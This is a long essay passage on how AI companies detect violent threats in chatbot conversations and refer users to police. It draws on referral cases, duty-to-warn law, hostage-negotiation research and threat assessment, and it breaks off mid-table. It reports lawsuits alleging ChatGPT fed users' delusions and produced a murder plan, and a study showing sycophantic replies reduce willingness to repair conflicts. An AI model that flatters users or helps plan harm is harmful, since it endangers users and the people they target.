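Neither closing Pavel's chat nor keeping him talking would warn his brother-in-law. The argument for telling someone else is that once a company has good reason to think the brother-in-law is in danger, it should alert people who can protect him. Unlike a chatbot, police officers can warn him at the workshop and stop Pavel on the road.

A company that accepts this argument can still close the account, or let the chatbot keep Pavel talking while a patrol car is on its way, but it can't treat either response as enough. For the handover to help, its staff have to find the serious threats among a huge number of angry remarks in time, and the police have to make things better when they arrive, which they don't always do.

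### How a chat reaches the police

The process that OpenAI described in April 2026 begins with an automated flag. If the software misses Pavel's chats, the later steps never start.

A trained reviewer then reads the flagged chat and considers whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether the user may commit violence. The answers can differ. A teenager who tries to trick ChatGPT into giving him weapons instructions so he can impress his friends has broken the rules but may be harmless. Pavel never asks for help with anything and could still be dangerous.

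Investigators at the next stage assess the overall risk against structured criteria, which OpenAI hasn't listed. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. In Brazil and in a Florida case, the report went first to the FBI, which passed it on, so local police depended on the FBI acting quickly.

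Each stage can lose or delay a case. The April 2026 post doesn't give the size of the review team, but the Pulitzer Center describes a woman on it who felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. A team that can't keep up can let cases wait, which is worst for the victim of someone who has just set out in a rage. It can instead pass on fewer cases, but then it is more likely to miss someone who has been quietly planning for months.

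### The "imminent and credible" test

A threat is imminent if the person may act soon. It is credible if they seem to mean it and could do it. "I'm going to the workshop now" is about as imminent as a threat can be, and it is more credible from Pavel, who lives nearby, than from a man on another continent.

OpenAI has loosened this test since 2025. In August of that year, its policy allowed reviewers to report a user they judged to be an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo, but didn't require them to. Under the April 2026 version, OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk. This version also allows for a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" when the user hasn't mentioned a target, means or timing.

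That wording gives reviewers a lot of discretion. Taken literally, a potential risk of credible violence means only that a risk might exist, which would cover a great many angry people. OpenAI presumably reads it more narrowly, or it would make far more reports than it does. But an outsider can't tell from the policy which cases qualify.

There was a good reason to loosen the test, because people who plan an attack over months are rarely about to act when somebody first notices them. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account about eight months before the attack, so a strict reading of "imminent" would have ruled out a report at the time. But an earlier report rests on weaker evidence. If OpenAI waits for Pavel to name a night, the police may have only an hour to find him, whereas a report after the first week would give them plenty of time but probably send them to a man who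 has only complained about his family.

### More than 200 reports in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. The company said they were making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots. Rijo points out that it disclosed little beyond the total. OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so readers can't tell whether referrals rose or fell.

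As evidence that the referrals work, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about the Brazilian farmer. Police accuse him of planning to kill his son to avoid paying child support, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). If that is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But OpenAI chose these two cases from more than 200, and a company is unlikely to choose one in which police frightened a harmless person, such as a novelist.

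OpenAI is more open about government requests. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for non-content data and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI now volunteers reports nearly three times as often as governments ask it for content, although the two counts cover different periods and a referral isn't the same as a request for data.

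OpenAI can refuse police requests for data. It reported receiving ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosing data in response to one. Nobody outside the company similarly checks the reports that OpenAI itself decides to make to the police. The public can't judge those reports without knowing what the police found. Two hundred reports that uncovered 50 real plans (the 50 is invented) would be a remarkable success. If they uncovered only two, OpenAI would have sent the police to many people with little result, though preventing even two murders might justify it.

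### A threat to a former girlfriend

The best public example of a useful referral comes from Palm Beach County, Florida. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup, and within weeks he wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. By May he was threatening her family too, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*'s coverage. An officer who read two months of his messages saw repeated rehearsal and planning in them rather than vague venting.

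OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave the messages to the county sheriff. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) puts that about six days before the arrest. It adds that he had told ChatGPT the woman didn't know about these threats. Deputies went to check on her and learned that he had been calling and texting her from a series of new numbers after she tried to block him. She had saved screenshots. The referral connected OpenAI's knowledge of the plan with her knowledge of the harassment, which neither closing his account nor talking to him patiently would have done.

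The man pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and a written threat to kill. He avoided prison, and the court withheld a formal conviction. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports a sentence of eight years' probation, with electronic monitoring for the first two. He must also stay away from his ex-girlfriend.

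Nobody knows whether he would have attacked her. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but according to his lawyer he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). I think most people would agree that the referral was still justified, because he was already harassing her and she was entitled to know how far his thinking had gone. One weakness is that the sheriff's office received only his side of the chats, a complaint the Brazilian farmer's lawyer also makes.

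### Two reports from Anthropic

Anthropic has also reported a user to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the case, drawing on reporting by The San Francisco Standard, a local news site. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned the account and contacted the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the Standard he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

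A company spokesperson said that the safeguards process had worked as intended. If so, the process left more than three days in which a man who said he was armed could have acted. Anthropic could at least alert its own security guards in the meantime, but a former girlfriend threatened by a user would have no such protection. Reviewers may also have been quicker to see danger because the threat was against their own company rather than a stranger. They had some reason to be nervous. Days later, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

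About six weeks after the San Francisco threat, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude early on a Saturday morning that she would shoot up the sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary. She is charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

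The report is easy to defend, because a named target and a new gun within a day would worry almost anyone, and Anthropic couldn't know that she thought of the chat as a diary. The felony charge is harder to defend if she was telling the truth, since people write things in diaries that they would never say to the person concerned. Florida's law on written threats covers messages that another person may view. A court may have to decide whether that includes a chat with software, and if it does, one reason will be that Anthropic's staff can read the chat.

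### The duty to protect in Tarasoff

Lawyers who want AI companies to report threats often start with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman when she came home from abroad. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did, but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and about two months later the student killed her.

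Her parents sued. The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person if the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient is a serious danger to that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else the situation calls for. The majority wrote that confidentiality matters but ends "where the public peril begins."

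The case supports telling someone, but it also shows how little that can achieve. The psychologist told the police, and Tarasoff still died without knowing about the threat. An AI company that makes a report and then does nothing more could repeat that failure. OpenAI's April 2026 post mentions contacting police, parents and trusted contacts, but not warning the person under threat. Warning the victim directly is difficult, since OpenAI may know her only as "my ex," and a message from a stranger about a murder plot could look like a scam. The police are better placed to find her, so a useful referral includes everything in the chats that would help them.

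Since 1976, American states have adopted different rules on whether therapists must report threats. California protects therapists from being sued if they make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about a serious threat to an identifiable person. Florida requires therapists to tell law enforcement about certain specific threats. Texas allows them to tell the police or medical staff but doesn't require it, and its Supreme Court declined to adopt the *Tarasoff* rule in 1999.

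None of this clearly binds OpenAI or Anthropic. American law doesn't usually make people responsible for stopping someone else's crime. The court in *Tarasoff* made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with the patient. The therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess them and has agreed to treat them. An AI company has never met its customer, and although its chatbot may sound like a therapist, the company doesn't have a therapist's license or knowledge of the person.

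Federal law also leaves the decision to the company. According to 虎嗅网, the Stored Communications Act lets a service disclose a user's data in an emergency but doesn't require it to, and sets no safety standards for the decision.

A court could still find a duty on another ground. People who voluntarily take on a task are sometimes liable for doing it carelessly. OpenAI reads flagged chats and says it notifies the police about imminent threats, so a victim's lawyer could argue that it took on the task of protecting potential victims. The argument is reasonable, but if companies can be sued for misjudging threats they read, less scrupulous ones have a reason not to review chats at all.

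### The lawsuits and Canada's Bill C-34

Most of the suits against OpenAI allege more than a failure to call the police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes one in which a woman accuses the company of worsening her stalker's delusions. According to her complaint, OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. A human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. She also sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. The company called it "extremely serious and troubling," she says, and then did nothing further. Police later arrested the man, and he faces four felony counts over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

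If her account is right, adding a human reviewer made the outcome worse, because the software had already blocked him. It would also mean OpenAI didn't have to guess who the victim was, since she had written to the company herself. A company that is serious about handing cases to human reviewers needs a way for people like her to reach them, and the reviewers need to see her report next to his chats.

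In another suit, summarized in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, ChatGPT allegedly fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him. The family would have a much weaker case if ChatGPT had refused and OpenAI had still told nobody. These suits therefore put more pressure on companies to fix what their chatbots say than to report users.

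The negligence suit over Tumbler Ridge bears more directly on reporting. If the family wins on that ground, companies will probably report more people, sometimes to protect themselves. A company that stays silent before a massacre may face ruinous damages and national anger, whereas most of the harm from reporting a man who was joking falls on him.

Legislation could set a clearer rule. On 10 June 2026 the Canadian government tabled Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, it is the first Canadian bill to put direct safety duties on AI chatbots. The Centre tested four popular chatbots in long conversations, and about one in three of its attempts to get harmful content succeeded. The same kind of attack succeeded about forty times as often on one product as on another.

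Those results support a duty to build chatbots that refuse, but they don't establish when a company should call the police. A reporting rule would need its own threshold, and someone would have to check for both needless reports and missed threats. It would also miss many users. The Centre notes that software developers can access the same models through a far more permissive channel, and a threat typed into a small developer's app may never reach anyone who could report it.

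### What can go wrong after a report

A police visit is dangerous in itself, particularly when the person is confused and officers wrongly expect him to be armed. In April 2026 an elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT about getting a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted the French authorities, according to Particle News. Police searched his home and found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalized against his will after leaving custody.

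People will disagree about whether that was a good outcome. He may have needed treatment and received it before he hurt anyone. But an armed raid is a terrible way to get a sick man to a doctor, and someone could easily have died. A company can't decide whom the police send, but it can lower the risk by telling them what it doesn't know, such as whether the user has a weapon, and by passing on any signs of mental illness.

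A company also can't decide what prosecutors do with a joke. The San Francisco man got off lightly, while the Florida woman faces a felony charge over messages she says she wrote for herself. In a case Geekflare covered, a teenager was arrested over a question to ChatGPT, and a school spokesperson said afterward that a threat causes alarm even when nobody intends it. That is true, and it explains why a school has to look into such a message, but not why a child should end up with a criminal record. These cases are a stronger argument against heavy-handed prosecution than against reporting, but a company knows roughly what tends to follow a call to the police and should take that into account.

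Handling every individual case correctly would still leave the problem of users who stop talking. 虎嗅网 raises the worry that people who fear surveillance will censor themselves, so that nobody hears about the risk. A justice who dissented in *Tarasoff* made much the same argument about patients. If he was right, reporting threats could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

Reporting threats may discourage people from disclosing them, and there is some evidence for this from therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across American states as they adopted duty-to-warn laws, and estimated that the mandatory ones raised homicides by about 5%. Perhaps patients with violent thoughts avoided treatment or kept quiet during it. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so one such study can't settle the matter. The comparison with chatbots is also loose, because a patient who avoids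 therapy loses a treatment that may work, whereas nobody has shown that talking to ChatGPT makes people less dangerous. But if chatbot users also keep quiet, the company has no threat to report.

The effect also depends on what users believe. The Florida woman apparently didn't realize that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts for the ordinary commercial purpose of improving the models, and many users may not know this. Someone who learns about this from a headline about an arrest may well conclude that mentioning any dark thought can bring the police. A mother with intrusive thoughts about her baby would then be among the first to stop mentioning them, though the policy was never meant for users like her.

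### The rules that companies don't publish

She would have less to fear if she could look up the rule. OpenAI at least describes its stages and its test. Anthropic had not published a threshold for either of its two reports when it made them. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or what happens to the chats that reviewers set aside.

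Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno looked for the same information in what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say on their websites about violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published their paper, *AI Accomplices?*, on 23 November 2026. The title of the accompanying research record, "The Illusion of AI Responsibility and Violent Content," suggests they were critical of what they found. They did not examine OpenAI, which has made far more known reports than Anthropic.

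Companies have one good reason to keep their detection rules secret. If OpenAI published the exact phrases that trigger a flag, a careful attacker would avoid them. But most of what Brinsa asks for is not about detection rules, and an attacker gains very little from learning who makes the final decision, how many reports led the police to a real plan, or how many people turned out to be harmless. Staffing hours are more sensitive, because someone might wait for a gap. A company could still promise that a person will read the most serious threats within an hour, on any day of the week, and publish how often it keeps that promise, so that we would know whether a threat typed on a Friday afternoon normally waits until Tuesday.

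## Evidence from hostage negotiation on keeping a person talking

The case for staying in the conversation rests on the assumption that talking makes an attack less likely. Police negotiators have worked on that assumption for about fifty years, often with armed people. Their results are encouraging, but most come from incidents in which officers had already surrounded the person. They are much weaker evidence about whether contact alone lowers the risk when someone is typing alone at home.

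### How police came to negotiate

Until the 1970s, police usually ended sieges by force, and some well-publicized failures cost many lives. At the 1972 Munich Olympics, the Palestinian group Black September killed eleven Israeli athletes, and a rescue attempt failed. Dolnik (2003), in *Contrasting Dynamics of Crisis Negotiations*, traces specialized hostage teams back to that failure. New York's police soon formed a negotiating team under Frank Bolz and Harvey Schlossberg, an officer with a doctorate in psychology, and the FBI adopted the method in 1973. Force has also succeeded since then. *Hostage and Crisis Incidents* (2021) gives the example of the British soldiers who freed hostages from the Iranian Embassy in London in 1980.

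Terrorist sieges turned out to be rare, and negotiators spent more of their time on trapped robbers, violent husbands and people in a mental health crisis, few of whom had planned a standoff. Some of these people resemble a chatbot user who makes a threat in a rage.

### The FBI's five steps

*Crisis (hostage) Negotiation* (Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano, 2005) describes the FBI's Behavioral Change Stairway Model, in which a negotiator moves from active listening to empathy, rapport, influence and finally behavior change. The negotiator has to show listening and empathy before rapport can form, and has to keep both up throughout (Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano, quoted in *Can you use hostage negotiation techniques to improve your life*).

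Active listening means listening in a way that lets the other person know you have heard them. Suppose a negotiator has reached Pavel, the carpenter from the earlier example, by phone before he leaves for the workshop. The negotiator could use these techniques:

| Technique | Purpose | Invented line |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Get more than a yes or no | "What happened tonight?" |
| Minimal encourager | Show attention without interrupting | "I see. Go on." |
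| Mirroring | Repeat his last words so that he explains them | "Everything you built?" |
| Paraphrase | Check the meaning | "So as you see it, he took your half of the workshop." |
| Emotion label | Name the feeling without judging who is right | "You sound humiliated." |
| "I" message | Tell him the effect of his words without accusing him | "I get worried when you talk about going over there." |
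| Pause | Leave him room to think or continue | "Take your time," and then silence |
| Summary | Put the facts and the feelings together | "You lost the workshop, nobody warned you, and tonight it feels unbearable." |

Empathy, the second step, means understanding how Pavel sees the situation and showing him that he has been understood. The negotiator doesn't have to agree with him. "That workshop meant a great deal to you" expresses empathy, while "he robbed you" takes Pavel's side. The method depends on this difference, though Pavel, drunk and furious, may not notice it.

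Rapport begins when Pavel treats the negotiator as someone worth talking to. He may give longer answers or mention something other than his brother-in-law. The negotiator can then try to influence him, for instance by asking him to sit down while they work out who could look at the ownership papers on Monday. Pavel would probably have taken this as an order in the first minute. The last step is the change in behavior, when he puts down his keys and stays at home.

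The model is popular with trainers, and Wells, an experienced negotiator, considers it useful for teaching, but researchers have tested it less than its popularity suggests. *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models*, published by CREST, a British security research center, asks colleagues in the field to reconsider whether the steps follow one another in a line. It lists a study of the timing as still in preparation. So even if negotiation works, we don't know that it works because negotiators follow these steps in this order.

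### How negotiated incidents end

Dolnik cites the FBI's database of hostage and barricade incidents, in which about 80% of incidents end without injury to hostages or perpetrators. He suspects the main reason is the lack of planning. Someone who takes a hostage on impulse is more likely to regret it as the hours pass.

The database has since grown. In *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents*, Neller and colleagues (2021) analyzed 7,216 incidents from 35 years to build tools that predict which incidents will end in surrender and which in violence. They warn that police forces choose whether to submit reports, so the database may not represent the incidents officers face. It also collects incidents in which police negotiated, so there is no comparison group of similar people whom nobody talked to.

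An incident described as "resolved peacefully" may not have ended in a negotiated surrender. *Understanding the Prevalence and Situational Characteristics of Hostage and Crisis Negotiation* (Grubb, 2020) covers all 166 recorded deployments of negotiators by two English police forces in 2015 and 2016. In 149 (90%), the person in crisis was not injured. Of those 149 incidents, 85 ended in a negotiated surrender, 46 ended when the person gave up without negotiating a surrender, and 18 ended by tactical intervention. In the other 17, one person was injured, one died by suicide, and the outcome is missing for 15.

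Only 11 of the 166 incidents involved a hostage or another victim. The largest group, 73 incidents, involved people who were suicidal or threatening to harm themselves. The 90% success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how often negotiators stop someone from attacking another person.

These figures can't show that talking caused the peaceful endings. Many people would have calmed down or sobered up anyway, and the most common length of an incident in Grubb's data was one hour. Police were also outside, which gave the person a strong reason to surrender whatever the negotiator said. To isolate the effect of talking, researchers would need similar incidents in which police surrounded the person but didn't talk to them, and police forces are unlikely to run that experiment.

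One figure in the negotiation literature is that 78% of armed assaults end in injury or death. Comparing that with the outcomes of negotiations doesn't show how much negotiating helps, because commanders tend to order an assault when talks have failed or somebody is already dying. Those incidents were probably more dangerous to begin with.

Bristow (1977), in *Preliminary Research on Hostage Situations*, collected five years of news reports and found injuries in 64% of the cases in which the authorities refused the hostage-taker's demands, but in only 7% of those in which they fully met them. The concessions may have prevented violence, or the authorities may have given way to people with modest demands, who were less dangerous anyway. Even if the concessions did help, conversation alone might not have.

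### When the captive is the target

Three FBI agents described American sieges where talking failed in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1991). In the summer of 1989, three men each held captive a family member or a woman he had lived with. Police negotiated in all three standoffs. Two lasted about seven hours and the third lasted 34. Each captive died, and each man then killed himself.

The agents argued that these women had never really been hostages. A hostage-taker threatens one person to get something from another, so he has a reason to keep the captive alive. These men wanted very little from the police. One asked for soft drinks and a chance to speak to the media, but he wouldn't discuss releasing the woman in return. The agents concluded that the men had held their captives to kill them. They suggested that the risk of murder followed by suicide rises with the number of warning signs,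 such as earlier violence toward the same victim.

They chose the three cases because each ended in deaths, so the cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They also described a Kentucky man who pulled a gun during a custody dispute and threatened to kill his wife, his son and himself. After about three hours of negotiation, he released everyone and surrendered. Talking may be worth trying even in a family dispute where someone has stated a plan to kill.

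Still, most users who threaten someone else while talking to a chatbot are probably more like the men in these cases than like a bank robber with hostages. Pavel isn't using his brother-in-law to bargain for anything, so if he wants the man dead, a negotiator has little to offer him in exchange.

One of the 1989 cases also shows that delay can be dangerous. A father in Mastic, New York, shot his 18-year-old daughter before the police arrived. For more than seven hours he assured officers that she was alive and that he was looking after her, while she bled to death. Gaining time helps only if the victim is safe in the meantime. A chatbot that keeps a man talking after he has hurt someone could do harm by taking his word that she is fine.

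### Trials of police training

Researchers have better evidence on the related question of whether teaching patrol officers to calm people down makes encounters safer. One such program, Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), trains officers to communicate with people in crisis and to slow an encounter down when they can.

Engel and colleagues tested ICAT de-escalation training in a randomized trial across nine police patrol divisions in Louisville, Kentucky, between 2018 and 2020. Divisions received the training at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare trained officers with those still waiting. Injuries to citizens fell by about 26% after the training, according to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, a US Justice Department review.

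*Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) reports a repeat of the test in Indianapolis, with a shorter, eight-hour course for 1,563 officers. The number of people on whom officers used force fell by 19.6%, and the number injured in those encounters fell by 25.2%. Injuries to officers did not rise significantly. But many of the improvements in officers' attitudes faded, and few supervisors reinforced the training. *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers* reports that use of force also fell in a 2025 trial of a different course in England, by Sanders and colleagues.

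This is much stronger evidence than the siege statistics, because officers were trained in random order. But the trials measured encounters between officers and the people they met, particularly how often officers used force. An officer who keeps talking for another five minutes may avoid starting a fight. A chatbot can't use force, so that benefit doesn't apply to it. The trials didn't measure whether the person later attacked somebody who wasn't there, which is what matters for Pavel's brother-in-law.

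### Listening is different from venting

Negotiators let people talk about their anger, and they listen in order to lower the person's arousal, meaning bodily agitation such as a racing heart and tense muscles. This can be mistaken for venting, which means releasing anger, for example by shouting, hitting a cushion or going over what the other person did. Research on anger gives little support to the idea that venting helps.

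*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that lower arousal reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations on average, which would leave the average participant less angry than about 74% of an untreated group. Meditation, mindfulness, relaxation and yoga all helped. Activities that raise arousal had almost no effect on average (0.02). Hitting or kicking objects made no reliable difference, and jogging made people angrier, although ball sports seemed to help.

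Calming activities worked when a digital device delivered them (0.40), and they worked better when they also addressed the person's thinking (0.73, against 0.34 when they did not). A chatbot could suggest slow breathing and then help the user look at the dispute differently.

Among people whom researchers had provoked beforehand, the benefit of calming down shrank to 0.22 and was no longer statistically significant. Kjærvik and Bushman still write that calming down works even for provoked people, which is more than that result supports. The benefit was large when participants rated their own anger (0.68) but close to zero when other people rated it (0.10). A user who has just threatened someone is likely to be provoked, and a chatbot usually has only his own word that he feels calmer.

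The review has no separate category for talking a grievance over with a listener, so it isn't direct evidence of what happens when a chatbot asks Pavel to describe the betrayal again. An older experiment by Bushman is closer to that situation. Students who had received an insulting review of their essay hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, and they ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who sat quietly. Bushman told SciTechDaily that "any good feeling we get from venting actually reinforces aggression." The 2024 review can't prove a claim that strong, but the claim is a good reason for a chatbot to ask once what happened, make sure it has understood, and then move on. Asking for the story every night could keep the user angry.

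Experiments with chatbots seem at first to show the opposite. Singapore Management University reports that people who spent ten minutes venting to a chatbot about a frustrating experience felt less anger and fear than when they wrote about one in a document. In *Managing Anger* (Li and Shih, 2026), 1,208 American workers recalled something that had made them angry at work. A chatbot then helped them see it differently, and their average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale. The study had no group that simply waited, so some of the drop may have come from time passing or from writing the event down.

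Li and Shih also tested whether acknowledging the person's feelings helps. Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, anger fell by 1.18 points when the chatbot did so and by 0.92 when it didn't. This small gain came partly from the chatbot claiming to share the user's hurt, which a company that forbids deception can't easily copy. Besides letting people vent, the chatbot kept offering other explanations for what the colleague had done.

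Making people feel better may not improve how they behave. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received flattering, agreeable replies about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who received more balanced ones, by 28% in one experiment and 10% in the other. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more. Its replies mentioned the other person less often and included less about how that person might see things. Willingness to apologize is very different from violence, but the result suggests that whether the other person's side ever comes up is a simple test of whether a chatbot is listening or just helping someone vent.

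### What a negotiator has that a chatbot lacks

Dolnik reproduces the FBI's list of eight conditions that make a hostage incident negotiable. The hostage-taker must want to live, make demands, and see the negotiator as someone who could hurt him but wants to help. Police must contain the location and be able to threaten force. The negotiator needs time to build trust, a reliable way to communicate, and access to the person who makes the decisions.

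On Friday night a chatbot can communicate with Pavel, and he makes his own decisions. It may have time, and he may want to live. But he has made no demands, and the chatbot can't threaten force or contain him.

Containment matters a great deal in hostage negotiation. Alexander explains in *Hostage Taking* that police secure the place where the hostage is held to protect the public and keep the incident there, and that both containment and communication become harder when police don't know the location. A company may not know where Pavel is either. A siege has a clear end, when the person comes out or officers go in, but a chat can end politely without reducing the danger.

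A negotiator also has help, whereas a chatbot usually has nobody else following the conversation. In Dolnik's account, a second negotiator takes notes, gives advice and watches how the first one is coping. Someone else commands the operation, so the negotiator can gain time by truthfully saying that a demand has to go to a higher authority.

Finally, a negotiator can offer the person something. Fuselier's *A Practical Overview of Hostage Negotiations* advises negotiators that food is negotiable but that they shouldn't send in more than the person asked for, so that even a drink can become something to bargain over. A chatbot can't get Pavel the workshop back, but it could offer to help him write to a lawyer, which might interest him.

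Dolnik points out that most kidnappings don't meet five of the FBI's eight conditions, because the police don't know where the kidnappers and victim are, yet negotiators resolve most of them. This is a reason not to treat the FBI's list as a strict test. But kidnappers usually want money and have to keep the victim alive to get it, while Pavel has no such reason to spare his brother-in-law.

### What could work in text

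In Grubb's data, negotiators rated text messaging 2.77 out of 5 for effectiveness, compared with 4.67 for the telephone and 4.47 for talking face to face. But they used text in only 13 deployments, possibly with people who were already harder to reach. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Examples*, negotiators have little choice but to text when a person in crisis insists on it. In KMPT's *National news story says text messaging may be useful*, a police lieutenant in Missoula, Montana, said that text hides the tone and emotion officers use to judge how serious a crisis is. There is little research on the subject. Rassti (2014) compared a negotiation by text with a spoken one, but two transcripts are too few to show which works better.

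The techniques that depend on words should transfer best to a chatbot, which can ask an open question, paraphrase, name an emotion and sum up what the user has told it. It may have an advantage over a tired officer because it doesn't get bored or offended. Mirroring is riskier, because repeating someone's last words sounds like interest on the phone but can look like a malfunction on a screen. Minimal encouragers are much less useful, since the user has finished the message before the chatbot replies.

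An "I" message can still be used if it is honest and clear, such as "I won't help you hurt him, and I'm not going to take sides about the workshop." "I'm hurting with you" is probably untrue, and Pavel may resent it if he notices.

Rapport and influence are harder to judge. Many people feel attached to a chatbot, so some rapport is possible, but a user can like a chatbot and still ignore its advice. A chatbot can ask for small, immediate steps, such as putting the car keys in another room, but it can't see whether the user has taken them, whereas a negotiator outside a house can watch someone come out with empty hands.

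Bringing in a relative may also help less than it seems. English negotiators used family members as go-betweens in 11 deployments and rated their helpfulness at 2.45 out of 5, the lowest of any group. Pavel's sister may know how to calm him, but she may also be part of the quarrel.

Silence changes the most when the conversation is in text. On the phone, a pause gives Pavel room to speak, and the negotiator can still hear him breathing or starting a car. In a chat, the chatbot can't tell whether he is thinking, asleep or on his way to the workshop. If he stops answering, a negotiator can call back or send an officer to the door, but a chatbot normally has to wait until he writes again.

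## Evidence from threat assessment on excluding a dangerous person

A threat assessment team may follow the same person for months. During that time someone has to decide whether a student who threatened a classmate may come back to school, or whether a worker who threatened his manager keeps his job. Specialists mostly advise against relying on removal, because the person can still come back, and the school or employer knows less about what he is doing once he is gone. This advice is sensible, but the evidence that schools can manage without long exclusions is stronger than the evidence that exclusion makes anyone more dangerous.

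### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessment began with the US Secret Service, which dealt with people who threatened public officials. Making a threat means saying that you will hurt someone, while posing a threat means moving toward doing it. Many people make threats without posing any danger, and some dangerous people never threaten anyone.

A school that expelled every student who threatened violence would lose nearly half its students. *The Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines*, a book chapter, cites a survey of 9,487 students in which more than half of the secondary school boys and about 40% of the girls said they had threatened someone with physical violence in the past year.

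Attackers, however, often give their targets no warning. The FBI report *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined police files on 63 people who carried out shootings in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. In 65% of the cases, the shooter had not threatened a target directly. The report cautions that the absence of a threat shouldn't reassure anyone, and that a threat doesn't prove an attack will follow.

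AASA's *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Intervention in Schools* describes how the authorities dismissed warnings from classmates before several school shootings, and how schools can also overreact to a student who was joking or frustrated. Threat assessment teams try to avoid both mistakes. A company that bans users only for explicit threats risks making both, since it will close the accounts of many angry people and keep serving a careful planner who never says what he intends.

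### From grievance to attack

Threat assessors often think of planned violence as a pathway. In slides from the Texas Judicial Commission on Mental Health, drawn from Homeland Security material, the pathway starts with a highly personal grievance. The person then begins to think about violence, researches and plans an attack, makes specific preparations, breaches security or some other boundary, and attacks. According to the slides, individual pathways differ and not every violent person follows one.

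Pavel, the carpenter in the invented case, has a grievance about the workshop and imagines beating his brother-in-law. He would be planning if he began to figure out when his brother-in-law would be alone. Instead, he gets drunk on Friday night and sets off, skipping most of the stages.

The stages matter because they leave different amounts of time to step in. According to the Star Tribune's *FBI ‘threat assessment’ teams around Minnesota*, the FBI calculates that someone preparing an attack is 24 hours to eight days from attempting it, whereas research and planning can last from a week to two years. In the FBI's study of shooters, investigators could establish the planning time of 34, and 26 of those had planned for at least a week.

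If a school removes someone early on the pathway, he may therefore be able to move along it unseen for months. The model is much less useful for a man who sets out in a rage, because threat assessment depends on signs that appear beforehand.

### The eight warning behaviors

*The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2012) proposes eight changes in behavior that suggest a person's risk is rising. Unlike a criminal record, these changes can appear or fade within weeks, so an assessor has to keep checking for them.

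In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) tested the list on 257 adults in the United States and Canada who said they had made an explicit threat between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 133 said they later committed or attempted violence, and 124 said they did not. The table gives the share of each group that reported each behavior, calculated from the study's counts.

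| Warning behavior | What it means | Later violent | Not violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or identifying with soldiers, police or earlier attackers | 62% | 16% |
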